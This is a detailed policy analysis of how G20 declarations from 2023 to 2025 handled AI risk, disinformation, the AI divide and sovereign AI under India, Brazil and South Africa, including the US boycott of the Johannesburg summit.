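| Responsible development, deployment and use | US President Joe Biden | The same phrase, as the aim of the list |

The source for Biden's position is the German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Summit*, which concluded that consensus on AI "proved elusive" and that leaders had made no additional commitments. Yoon, by contrast, welcomed a consensus "to work together to establish global AI governance". The German Marshall Fund was closer to the wording, since the leaders agreed to discuss governance, not to establish it. But it slightly understated the result, because the promise to hold those discussions was itself a new commitment.

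### India's position at home and abroad

India's government was undecided about regulating AI during its presidency. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law or "regulating the growth of AI in the country" (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*). Around the same time, the electronics and information technology ministry published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". In June, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", according to AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

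The changes continued after the summit. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued a replacement. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed officials, executives and scholars, attribute the inconsistency to disagreement inside the government. The technology ministry preferred light regulation, and one official blamed the advisory on another agency's influence. Mohanty and Sahu see the government's general "pro-innovation" preference reflected in the G20 text. This is plausible, but it is unclear which delegation proposed the phrase, and the leaders' list also includes "regulation".

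Modi's speeches covered more risks than the declaration. Two weeks before the G20 summit, he told business leaders that they and governments had to deal with algorithmic bias, its effects on society and the need to retrain workers (PMIndia, 2023). In December, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit in Britain, he went much further at a New Delhi meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. He warned of deepfakes and of terrorists obtaining AI-equipped weapons, said AI could play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century", and asked for a global framework with protocols for testing "high-risk or frontier AI tools" (PMIndia, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023*, 2023). He also said that all G20 members had reached an understanding about the risks of using AI. The declaration offers little support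 for that, since members had agreed only to take those risks into account and to discuss governance further.

India has kept asking for both access to AI and safeguards. At the Johannesburg summit in 2025, Modi called for a global compact on AI based on transparency, human oversight, safety by design and the prevention of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *At G20, PM Modi Calls For Human-Centric AI* (2025). In June 2026, after India held its own AI summit, Modi said all democratic countries should have access to AI models that would help them protect critical systems, and he proposed common testing frameworks, according to posts published by PMIndia (2026).

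India also presented itself in 2023 as a voice for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The clearest result was the admission of the African Union as a permanent member, which Modi called historic. The German Federal Government's *A new collaboration between North and South* took a similar view of the summit. The seat mattered for AI mainly after the summit, because the leaders welcomed the African Union in the same declaration that contains the AI passage. The African Union therefore had no vote on that passage, but every later G20 text would need its consent.

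The AI passage does little for the countries India said it represented. It does not mention developing countries, although the 2019 guidance for policymakers had asked for "special attention" to their inclusion. Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders welcomed a training initiative on the use of data for development, which Modi described as for the Global South, and the paragraphs on infrastructure mention low- and middle-income countries.

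### Did India widen the idea of risk or put growth first?

The argument that India put growth first rests on the pro-innovation commitment, and comparing that commitment with the 2019 guidance strengthens it. The 2019 guidance aimed to maximise and share AI's benefits while "minimizing the risks and concerns". In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI far more prominent, the leaders still wanted to maximise the benefits but committed only to taking the risks into account.

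The pro-innovation sentence is the only one in the passage about how governments will regulate. The passage also contains firmer words, but "mitigate risks" describes a purpose of the promised talks, and the text names no one responsible for the issues that "must be addressed".

A better defence is that growth and risk reduction can go together in a poor country. If missing out on AI is itself a harm, then an AI service that gives a farmer good advice prevents harm, and rules that delay the service cause it. India's work on infrastructure gives this argument some support. But the argument depends on who receives the benefits, and a government could "maximise" them while a few companies kept nearly all the gains. The leaders did promise to "equitably share" benefits, but only in connection with the talks, not in the sentence on regulation.

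The leaders' list of AI issues is short compared with the thirteen risks that Mohanty and Sahu identified a year later for Indian policymakers. It clearly covers privacy, discrimination and unsafe products. It covers two more indirectly, since human oversight bears on loss of control and the equitable sharing of benefits bears on global inequality. The AI passage omits the other eight, including job losses, market concentration, harmful content, chemical and biological weapons, and superintelligence. Some of these appear elsewhere in the declaration, but not as risks of AI.

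India's infrastructure agreement widened the G20's idea of digital harm. Members agreed that exclusion had a cause governments could act on, and on what a better system would look like. But a country could follow all twelve principles without using AI, and the only AI harm mentioned in the framework is algorithmic bias, which the G20 had recognised in 2019.

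## How did Brazil bring disinformation and inequality into the G20's account of AI risk in 2024?

Brazil's presidency added disinformation and inequality to the G20's agreed account of AI risk. In September 2024 the digital ministers accepted that AI affects how fast and how widely disinformation spreads, and they noted "with concern" that it might widen digital divides. In November the leaders kept much of this in weaker form and added a passage on workers. Argentina's government objected that the text promoted limits on free speech.

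### How AI entered the passage on disinformation

At Maceió on 13 September 2024, the G20 digital ministers agreed that digitisation and new technologies "such as artificial intelligence" had "dramatically impacted the speed, scale, and reach" of misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. Misinformation is false content spread by mistake, while disinformation is meant to deceive. The ministers added that economic incentives make the problem worse. In their account, AI is one of several causes and amplifies harm that people and companies were already doing.

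*Mapping the Information Integrity Debate and Informing the Agenda of the G20* (Gillwald, Berger and Orembo, 2024), a background report for the working group, explains more fully how AI contributes to disinformation. Generative AI makes content cheaper to produce, and social media and search services already distribute huge volumes of it. Suppose someone spreads a rumour that polling stations have closed, to keep people from voting. A language model can write hundreds of versions in several languages within minutes. A platform's recommendation system then shows people the versions that get the most reactions, because the platform earns money from attention. Automated advertising may then pay the website that started the rumour. The report also counts errors as a danger, since AI systems produce false information even when nobody intends to deceive.

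This is a good explanation of why more false content appears, but it doesn't show that more people believe it. The ministers made a claim about its spread but did not estimate its effect on elections or public opinion. Gillwald and colleagues call for much more research, especially in developing countries, and note that AI can also help detect disinformation earlier.

G20 leaders acknowledged the need to counter disinformation campaigns at Bali in 2022, so João Brant, the Brazilian presidency's secretary for digital policy, was not quite right when he said in the Associated Press' *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation* that the G20 had never before recognised the problem. The Maceió ministers went further than the Bali leaders by connecting disinformation with AI, calling for transparency from platforms and defining what they wanted to protect.

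### What "information integrity" means

The ministers defined information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information and knowledge available in good time. A country can therefore have information integrity even if some people there lie online, as long as others can easily find out the truth. The ministers warned that without it, people may lose trust in public institutions, democratic processes and the digital economy.

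The term "information integrity" comes from business, where it referred to the security of a company's data. A policy brief by the M20, a media initiative, describes it as the successor to "information disorder", which had replaced "fake news" (Press Council's *M20 Initiative seeks comments, suggestions on information integrity policy brief*). Santos saw Brazil's use of the term as an attempt to move the debate from fighting falsehood to a positive aim (*Why Do We Need to Discuss So-called "Information Integrity"?* (2024)). A Brazilian columnist who attended the working group's event in São Paulo that spring still found it a "slick concept" (Agência Pública's *In the G20, Brazil lists “information integrity” as a principle* (2024)). Gillwald and her co-authors concede that the term needs further definition, especially where it might be given legal weight.

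### What ministers asked of platforms, AI developers and governments

The ministers stressed the need for "transparency and responsibility" from digital platforms and promised to seek to work with them. They were more specific about AI, asking for systems that personalise, moderate or generate content to be ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight. "Auditable" presumably means that someone other than the developer can check how a system behaves, for example whether a moderation system deletes more posts in one dialect than in another. Human oversight would let a person reverse such a deletion.

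The ministers also thought that content authentication and provenance mechanisms "may help" identify AI-generated material. These mechanisms attach a record of origin to an image or video, or hide a mark in it that software can read. The ministers were right to be cautious, because the mechanisms are more useful to honest publishers than they are effective against people who want to deceive, who can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one.

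For governments, the ministers attached a menu of possible policies. These include:

- teaching people to judge what they read online
- supporting news, science and culture
- giving independent researchers access to data from platforms and AI systems
- encouraging companies to publish how they look for and deal with harm to human rights

The menu also covers regulation, but each government can choose binding rules, company self-regulation or a mixture of the two. Ministers only "encourage" countries to use the menu.

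### The AI divide becomes a risk

In 2019 G20 ministers had already listed new digital divides among the challenges of AI. At Maceió they named the "potential risk presented by AI in widening digital divides within and between countries" and referred to an "AI divide". The AI divide is a gap in computing power, data, skills and influence over AI, so a country can be disadvantaged even if everyone there is online. Its universities may lack the chips to train a model, and foreign models may work badly in its languages.

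Mielli, Brazil's negotiator on AI, argued that only a few countries develop AI, although people everywhere use it (G20 Brasil, *For the first time, the fight against disinformation*, 2024). Brazil wanted each country to be able to develop technology that reflects its own culture and languages. Mielli told the Associated Press that China and the United States were among the countries that disagreed during the negotiations, but would not give details.

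The ministers' remedies included capacity building, joint research, better use of data and computing resources, and open-source technology. An open-source model can help a university adapt AI to a local language without the developer's permission, although the university still needs computers to run it. The ministers also wanted AI systems to use varied and representative data so that the systems would not reinforce discrimination. This connected the older concern about bias with the question of whose languages and societies the data represent.

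The annex on AI resources recommends targeted support for low- and middle-income countries so they can determine "their own digital and AI future". It does not specify who would pay or how much. It also reports that few G20 countries could accurately estimate their total spending on AI research and development.

The ministers' Maceió principles on digital identity recommend "preserving non-digital ways to prove identity" so that nobody loses access to essential services. India's 2023 framework had not recommended an offline alternative for people who cannot use a digital system.

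### Why Brazil wanted this, and what UNESCO did

On 8 January 2023, after months of false claims online that the presidential election had been rigged, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. At the 2024 São Paulo event, the Brazilian government (2024) scheduled a panel on protecting elections and public institutions from "the political instability of online extremism".

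Brazil was also in a dispute over online platforms at home. A bill to regulate them had stalled in Congress in 2023. The Supreme Court then blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, after a long conflict over the company's reluctance to block certain users, mostly far-right activists accused of undermining democracy. The block lasted from August to October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), so X was unavailable in Brazil when the ministers met in Maceió. Santos notes that the idea of information integrity had guided Brazilian efforts to defend platform regulation. An agreed G20 text would have been useful to that campaign.

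Brazil placed disinformation, a largely political problem, under the heading of trust in the digital economy, perhaps because the G20 is an economic forum. The argument is reasonable, since people who cannot tell a real shop or medical notice from a fake one will buy less online and are easier to defraud. Inequality was easier to fit in because President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had made it the main theme of Brazil's G20 presidency.

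UNESCO supplied much of the intellectual material. It commissioned the mapping report and a companion volume of policy options from Research ICT Africa, the Cape Town think tank that later advised South Africa's presidency. The researchers coordinated with officials in the Brazilian president's communication secretariat, so the reports are better read as support for Brazil's agenda than as an independent assessment of it. UNESCO afterwards welcomed the ministers' emphasis on transparency as "aligning fully" with its guidelines on platforms. But in the paragraph on information integrity, only "the Brazilian presidency" acknowledges UNESCO's contributions.

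Brazil also started a project that did not require every member's agreement. In May 2024 Paulo Pimenta, the minister for social communication, announced an initiative on climate information with the UN and UNESCO, as reported in G20 Brasil's *Brasil announces the launch of a global initiative to promote information integrity* (2024). The Maceió declaration only records the announcement.

### From Maceió to the leaders in Rio

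The declaration that leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November repeats the sentence about AI and disinformation almost word for word, but it does not include the term "information integrity" (G20, 2024).

| Subject | Digital ministers, Maceió | Leaders, Rio |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of disinformation | AI and digitisation affect its speed, scale and reach; economic incentives make it worse | The same claim, without economic incentives |
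| Platforms | Ministers "seek to work with" them | Leaders "will work with" them |
| Information integrity | A definition and an annex of policies | Only a mention of "healthy information ecosystems" |
| AI that selects or generates content | Auditable, with human oversight; provenance marking may help | Transparency and explainability |
| Digital divides | Concern that AI may widen them | Divides are "growing"; AI is not named as a cause |
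| Help for developing countries | Capacity building, joint research, computing resources, open-source tools | Capacity building and cooperation |
| AI and work | Nothing | Risks to workers' rights and well-being |

Leaders' declarations have to cover far more subjects, so some shortening was inevitable. Argentina's objections may also have played a part. Diplomats said that its delegates had resisted clauses on regulating online speech, according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pivots to pragmatism in first talks with China's Xi*. Yet the fuller Maceió text contains no Argentine reservation. Argentina may have become readier to object because, between the two meetings, Donald Trump won the American election and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, visited him in Florida.

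The leaders strengthened some of the language from New Delhi, where they had promised an approach to regulation that "takes into account the risks" of AI. In Rio they promised one that "will limit risks", a stronger commitment because a government could fail to meet it. They also recognised the need to include the voices of developing countries in discussions of AI governance, a point missing from the New Delhi passage. Brazil returned to unequal access in 2025, when it chaired BRICS and the group's leaders issued a statement on AI.

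The passage on work was new to the G20's statements on AI under these presidencies. Leaders acknowledged that AI creates opportunities for workers but also "poses ethical concerns and risks for their rights and well-being". They encouraged companies to use social dialogue, which includes talks with unions, and other forms of consultation when introducing new technology. They also welcomed labour ministers' decision to draw up guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI at work. In a separate paragraph on culture, the leaders called for more global discussion of how AI affects copyright holders.

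Blanchet (2024), in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, credits trade unions and social movements with much of this. The L20, the unions' G20 group, had proposed guidelines on AI in the workplace, so its influence is plausible. The article appeared on the presidency's website, though, and overstates the result in places. Blanchet writes that the leaders required collective negotiation over AI, but their passage on AI only encourages social dialogue and consultation.

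### What civil society groups wanted beyond the official text

Four of the G20's engagement groups, representing civil society, trade unions, think tanks and women, published a joint position on AI on 10 September 2024, three days before the ministers met. Officials were already finishing the ministers' text by then. The groups had prepared for the joint position at a think-tank event in São Luís, where the working group met in June (Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

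The ministers had encouraged companies to publish how they check for harm to human rights. The *São Luís Declaration* (2024), issued by four G20 engagement groups, went further and called for such assessments to be mandatory for high-risk AI, with external audits and independent oversight. It also called for developers to report the capabilities and limits of advanced models, and for people to be able to contest automated decisions about them.

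On inequality, the groups asked for fair pay for data labellers, the often badly paid workers who sort and mark the examples AI systems learn from. They also wanted shorter working hours without loss of pay, presumably so that workers would share in the gains from automation. They called for reform of intellectual property law, arguing that large companies use trade secrets to withhold data and keep their systems opaque. The Maceió ministers, however, repeatedly promised to respect intellectual property, and their annex protects "industrial secrets" even when researchers get access to company data.

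The groups also proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, an idea Ursula von der Leyen had raised in New Delhi, but they wanted it based in a developing country. They asked rich countries to fund AI infrastructure through development aid. Neither proposal appears in the Maceió or Rio declarations.

The São Luís Declaration covers discrimination, labour, the environment and unequal power but does not mention disinformation, which suggests that the groups behind it did not see information integrity as the most urgent AI issue for the G20.

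### Does information integrity license censorship?

Argentina signed the Rio declaration but dissociated itself from parts of it. Milei's office listed among its objections the "promotion of the limitation of freedom of expression in social networks" (MercoPress (2024)). This exaggerates the text, in which the leaders asked platforms for transparency and "responsibility" but did not call for the removal of any content. Still, "responsibility" is vague enough to include removal, and many governments would read it that way.

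A better argument against the Maceió text concerns its definition of information integrity. The text treats integrity as a quality of the whole information ecosystem, which almost any statement could affect, whereas a law against fraud or incitement applies to particular statements, and a court can decide whether a particular person made them. Someone must also decide which information is reliable and accurate, and a government that does so will be tempted to find its critics unreliable. The G20 includes governments, such as those of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, that imprison people for what they publish. The ministers' references to "applicable legal frameworks" cover those governments' censorship laws too.

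As safeguards, the ministers said that measures should be consistent with international law, non-discriminatory and open to participation by all stakeholders, and they ended the annex by calling it "key to safeguard freedom of expression and access to information". Under their definition, information should be diverse, which is hard to reconcile with a single official truth. Most of the recommended policies, such as education and support for journalism, do not involve removing content. A defender could also argue that governments determined to censor would do so without the G20's approval.

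These safeguards are weaker than the ones UNESCO's own consultants had recommended. Gillwald, Berger and Orembo (2024), in *Possible Approaches to Promoting Information Integrity and Trust in the Digital Environment*, wanted any restriction to have a legal basis, serve a legitimate purpose, and be necessary and proportionate. They also wanted narrow definitions of "disinformation" and "safety", and regulators independent of political and commercial interests. Under this test, a government might justify a ban on faked videos of candidates in the last days before an election, but a ban on content that "harms information integrity" would fail because nobody could predict what it covered.

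The ministers referred instead to international law in general terms. For most members, that law includes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and allows only limited restrictions on it. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither.

The Maceió ministers asked for transparency about algorithms and content moderation, but did not ask governments or courts to disclose the removals they order. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), Brazilian courts secretly ordered American companies to take down political content and suspend users' profiles, and forbade them to tell the users. USTR was arguing for trade penalties, so its account is one-sided. Still, people who do not know about an order cannot easily challenge it. The declaration does not authorise censorship, but a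 government that censors could cite it without breaching any specific condition in it.

### Brazilian law and American tariffs since 2024

In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled on platforms' liability for illegal content they host. On 9 July Trump threatened 50% tariffs on Brazilian goods, citing these rulings, the prosecution of Bolsonaro and a supposed trade deficit, according to Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* (2025). Days later the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, opened an investigation into "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies" and other trade practices (USTR).

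The US Supreme Court struck down the 50% tariffs in February 2026, but the administration used the investigation to impose new 25% tariffs on certain goods from 22 July (Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026)). Researchers interviewed for Ferreira's *Tarifaço* (2026) thought the United States had distorted the facts and used the issue as a pretext. The investigation's findings also covered electronic payments, ethanol and deforestation, so it is hard to tell how much the dispute over speech contributed to the tariffs.

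Brazil's general AI law is still unfinished. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, a few weeks after the Rio summit. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could reach a deal (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress delayed it until after the 2026 elections, leaving companies to follow the electoral court's rules during the campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, reported that it would require AI developers to pay copyright holders.

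## What did South Africa add in 2025, and what did it fail to get agreed?

South Africa gave AI its own G20 task force, launched two programmes to help developing countries build and govern AI, and got leaders to support "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". It did not get a joint ministerial declaration on AI, and the leaders' text contains nothing about disinformation, the concentration of the AI market or AI's effects on workers. The United States blocked the digital ministers' text and boycotted the leaders' summit, but it was only partly responsible for these failures, because other governments had already weakened South Africa's drafts.

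### Why AI got its own task force

Before 2025 the G20 dealt with AI mainly in the Digital Economy Working Group. In its concept note, South Africa's presidency proposed a separate Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development to collect other groups' work on AI in areas such as jobs, education, the environment and farming. South Africa wanted the task force to span both G20 tracks, one led by finance ministries and central banks and the other by the sherpas. This was sensible because digital ministers can agree that Africa needs more computing power but seldom control the money to pay for it.

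At the third meeting, in Limpopo province, South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, called the task force the "nerve centre" for monitoring and shaping how every G20 working group addressed AI. In practice it stayed close to the digital group. Its first two meetings were scheduled directly after that group's, and its ministers met in Cape Town on 30 September, a day after the digital ministers. The task force ministers' outcome, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), annexes the digital ministers' text and repeats some of its sentences. It contains no promise of money from finance ministries.

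South Africa's task force began with a concept note that listed many harms, including labour exploitation, environmental damage and the concentration of data and power, according to Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three*. Research ICT Africa wrote in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) that the aim was to examine the whole AI supply chain. This runs from mining minerals to the people who label data and moderate content, and on to data centres that use a lot of water and electricity.

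The chair's statement is much narrower. It covers data governance, AI in public services, scientific research, information integrity, and the representation of languages and cultures, followed by the two new programmes. It does not mention miners, data labellers or market power.

South Africa did continue India's 2019 argument that countries should profit from their own data. An annex to the G20 statement reports that the discussions encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, "including where they extract data value". It also links data governance to consent and compensation for rights holders. This is a mild version of India's argument, since companies can ignore the encouragement.

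### Who withheld agreement

The clearest account of the objections concerns the digital ministers' text of 29 September. Research ICT Africa, whose staff saw the negotiations, recalls that the United States sent no one to the room in the week before. In a virtual statement, the United States disagreed with substantial parts of the draft, saw little value in negotiating line by line and recommended a chair's statement. The other delegations carried on for four days and reached a text that everyone present accepted. At the ministers' meeting, the American representative "effectively vetoed" it.

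South Africa's original draft had stronger language on human rights, marginalised communities and the representation of the Global South than the final text. Other delegations diluted much of this language, often by returning to wording from earlier presidencies. When the text became a chair's statement, South Africa had no opportunity to restore the stronger language, so it published in its own name a compromise it had made to win everyone's agreement.

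It is less clear who withheld agreement from the task force's text a day later. The United States is the obvious candidate, but Research ICT Africa blamed "key G20 Member States", in the plural, for a "collapsed compromise". *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy ministers' chair's summary named the 17 members that fully endorsed it, which left out the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The AI statement has no such list, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments supported it.

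The reasons are also only partly known. Ramburuth and colleagues at the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, describe a general clash between South Africa's development priorities and the free-market positions of the United States and Argentina, including over intellectual property. The lack of agreement extended beyond AI, as twelve ministerial meetings that year ended with chair's statements and nine with negotiated documents.

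Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) describes the missing declaration as a "binding commitment". G20 declarations are not binding, but South Africa did fail to secure a text that later chairs could have quoted to other governments. The South Centre (2025), which represents developing countries, still supported the chair's statement and thought the task force had addressed priorities "championed by developing country G20 members".

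### How leaders adopted a declaration without the United States

President Trump's government boycotted the Johannesburg summit of 22 and 23 November 2025. Trump had accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. The United States also told South Africa not to issue a joint declaration and to call any text a chair's statement, according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). A chair's statement looked more likely than a joint declaration until the last moment, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *On paper, it was Africa’s G20*.

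South Africa found ways around the objection. Leaders usually adopt the declaration at the end of the summit, but this time they did so at the start, CBS News' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration* reported. The text opens "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which made it a statement by those who came. Ramburuth and colleagues explain that negotiators chose this wording to work around the American absence. The negotiators also offered Argentina a chance to voice its discontent at the summit. The sherpas negotiated for 23 extra hours in their final meetings.

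The Institute for Economic Justice sat in on the negotiations as an official partner of South Africa's sherpa team, so it is well placed to describe how the deal was made. But when it calls the presidency a "massive diplomatic success", it is partly judging its own side's work. Its criticisms of the text are more persuasive because they are also partly criticisms of its own side.

Accounts differ on how complete the consensus was. Ramaphosa's spokesperson, Vincent Magwenya, said the other members had adopted the declaration unanimously. Kirton (2025), who directs the G20 Research Group, also counts the 20 other members as having issued it by consensus. But Argentina withdrew its support at the last minute over references to geopolitical issues, according to The Nation's *G20 split as South Africa pushes through declaration over US objections*. "Consensus" is accurate only if Argentina's objection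 counts as a reservation. Only 67% of members sent their leaders, and Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin stayed away, according to Sasipornkarn (2025) in *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott*.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI caused the boycott. American officials took part in the trade working group throughout the year, and Argentina's complaint was about geopolitics. The missing American endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what the United States thought of the leaders' paragraphs on AI. Its veto of the digital ministers' text is stronger evidence, because that text was about digital policy.

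The White House accused South Africa of having "weaponized" its presidency, in a statement carried by Arab News. The two governments also quarrelled over the handover, because South Africa refused to let Ramaphosa pass the presidency to a junior US embassy official. In the closing paragraphs of their declaration, the leaders said that all members should take part in G20 events "on an equal footing", but the United States excluded South Africa in 2026.

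### The four paragraphs on AI

The AI section of the leaders' declaration is paragraphs 44 to 47. In paragraph 44, the leaders welcome "the work of the Task Force" and commend South Africa's leadership, but they do not endorse the chair's statement.

In paragraph 45, on governance, the leaders reaffirm the 2019 AI principles and repeat the New Delhi list of matters that "must be addressed", adding only data governance. They still do not say who should address them. The list includes safety and human oversight, but the leaders do not explain what AI should be safe from or who should oversee it.

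Some small changes in wording weaken the Johannesburg text. In New Delhi, leaders promised "further discussions on international governance for AI". In Johannesburg they promised "further discussions to unlock the full potential of AI", share its benefits and mitigate its risks, dropping the phrase about international governance. In Rio they recognised the need to include the voices of developing countries. In Johannesburg this became the voices of "developed and developing countries", which removes most of the point because developed countries already had a voice. The Johannesburg text includes the Rio promise of an approach to regulation that "will limit risks" only through a general reference to the earlier declarations.

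The leaders also recognise the role of the United Nations, "alongside other relevant existing fora", in promoting cooperation on AI. Ramburuth and colleagues welcome this because the biggest producers of AI, particularly China, the United States and the European Union, now dominate its governance. But they object that the phrase about other fora weakens the statement, and that the UN has no AI rules it could enforce. The second objection matters more, because even without that phrase the UN would have no power to inspect a company or stop a product.

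Paragraph 46 concerns the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which UNESCO set up under South Africa's presidency. The facility helps officials draw up a national plan for using AI and covers five policy areas, from infrastructure to innovation. A country without AI specialists in its civil service could use it to learn what others have tried before drafting its own law.

In paragraph 47 the leaders welcome the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, meant to speed up the African Union's AI strategy. Ramburuth and colleagues list its targets, which are to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 court staff, reach 2,000 teachers and students and 30 education officials in 15 countries, and support 1,500 researchers through an incubator. There are no targets for chips, data centres or money, although the leaders name computing power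 first among Africa's needs.

| Subject | South Africa's plan | Task force chair's statement | Leaders' declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A declaration that "will commit the G20" to ethical and accessible AI | A text in the chair's name | Four paragraphs, without the United States |
| Computing power for Africa | Part of AI for Africa, with voluntary support | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
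| UNESCO's policy facility | Help with strategies, policies and laws | "Welcomed", for policies that respect human rights | "Note"; human rights not mentioned in that paragraph |
| Value of data | Fair distribution | Compensation; contributions from companies | "Data governance", as one item in a list |
| Market concentration | Named as a barrier | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI's effect on jobs | Named as a barrier | Nothing | Nothing |
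| Disinformation | Named as a harm | A theme | Nothing |

Konstantinos Komaitis argues in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* that by staying away the United States risks becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker". This could prove true of AI standards generally, but the four Johannesburg paragraphs set no rules, so they would not require an American company to change anything it does.

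### Sovereign AI and the dependence it is meant to cure

Sovereign AI means a country's or region's own capacity to build and run AI, which requires computing power, data, models and skilled people. The Johannesburg leaders named similar elements but did not define the term.

Suppose a health ministry runs its patient advice line on a foreign company's model over the internet. The company can raise its price, change the model overnight or withdraw it, and the company's home government can order it to stop serving the country. Patients' questions go to servers abroad. The model may also answer badly in isiZulu or Hausa because its developers had few texts in those languages, and the ministry may have no staff who can find out why.

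These problems need different solutions. A local data centre would keep the questions in the country but would not improve the answers in isiZulu. Better local-language data would improve the answers but leave the ministry dependent on the same supplier. If the ministry ran a downloaded open model on its own machines, no company could switch it off, but the ministry would need engineers, reliable electricity and chips, which it would almost certainly have to import. The digital ministers' chair's statement encourages both open-source and local-language models, and elsewhere the G20 text mentions "vendor lock-in", the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a system depends on it. For most African countries, sovereign AI could realistically mean having the skills and data to change suppliers, rather than building everything themselves.

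South Africa's complaint about dependence was also economic. If foreign companies owned the models and kept the profits, a local data centre alone would not stop the data extraction South Africa had warned of.

The leaders wrote of "Africa-centric" capabilities rather than national ones, which makes sense because few African countries could pay for large computing centres or gather enough text in every language on their own. Research ICT Africa reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has argued for shared data sets and jointly developed models, which would reduce the computing each country needs. But pooling data means letting it cross borders, so a government that takes data sovereignty to mean keeping all its data at home will find it hard to join.

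The G20 leaders want Africa to have "sovereign" capabilities, but these would rest on voluntary contributions and "long-term partnerships", and the partners with money and chips are mostly foreign. An outsider can pay for a data centre that an African university then owns and runs. But if the investor keeps control of the machines and software, Africa remains dependent on outsiders. The leaders' only condition is that investment should "generate sustainable value on the continent", which does not settle who controls what is built.

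### What happened to information integrity

Both chair's statements cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In the digital ministers' text of 29 September, the G20 chair describes the risks of generative AI, including non-consensual explicit images, fraud, identity theft and the manipulation of public opinion. The chair identifies children, women, disabled people and the elderly as among the most exposed. The chair also reports a workshop on how cheaply AI can now produce deepfakes, which considered how to detect them and how AI applications and platforms could watermark and label them.

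According to this first statement, "the G20 members" took part in the workshop. The task force's statement a day later repeats the passage but changes this to "some G20 members". The change may be a correction, or a government may have wanted to distance itself from the work. Either way, the workshop produced ideas about what platforms could do, a weaker result than the call for transparency and responsibility that ministers had agreed at Maceió.

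None of the 122 paragraphs in the leaders' declaration mentions disinformation, deepfakes or information integrity. The closest passages condemn violence against women "online and offline", refer generally to safety and trust in the digital economy, and support reducing the risks of AI in finance. Leaders had mentioned disinformation in both Bali and Rio, so the omission was a loss.

It is unclear who removed the wording. The United States had no part in drafting the leaders' text, so it cannot have removed the words itself, although negotiators may have hoped to make the declaration easier for it to accept. Argentina is a plausible cause because it took part in the negotiations until the end and had objected in Rio to limits on speech on social networks, but no account from the negotiations confirms this. South Africa may also have dropped the subject to protect others it cared about more,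 such as debt and food prices.

Favourable commentary has obscured the omission. Atlantic Council commentator Komaitis credits the declaration with linking information integrity to "democratic resilience", and African Business' *What the G20 Declaration means for the host continent* says it commits to closing the digital divide, partly by investing in cybersecurity. The declaration contains neither the link nor the commitment. Komaitis also quotes the phrase "development-oriented", which the chair's statements, but not the leaders' declaration, apply to AI, so he may have conflated the documents.

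### Money, voluntary terms and foreign suppliers

African critics mostly accept the Johannesburg declaration's aims but doubt the means of achieving them. *Africa at the centre*, from the Nigerian technology site TechCabal, raises three questions that the declaration does not answer: whether the AI for Africa initiative would attract substantial funding, who would run it, and how soon startups and researchers would have infrastructure they could use.

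Ramburuth and colleagues call the AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak" and criticise it for dropping Rio's language on workers and the digital divide. The section does drop the language on workers, but the digital divide returns in paragraph 108, where leaders reaffirm earlier promises on connectivity without mentioning AI. Ramburuth and colleagues also object to the formula "voluntary technology transfer on mutually agreed terms", which the declaration uses for energy technology, because it lets patent and copyright holders decide what poorer countries can obtain.

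The word "voluntary" occurs 27 times in the declaration, compared with 8 in Rio's and 30 in New Delhi's. South Africa had proposed voluntary funding from the start, perhaps because it knew that nobody would accept more. Its concept note already described AI for Africa as relying on "voluntary and in-kind commitments" from governments and companies, so the negotiations were not the only reason for the thin funding.

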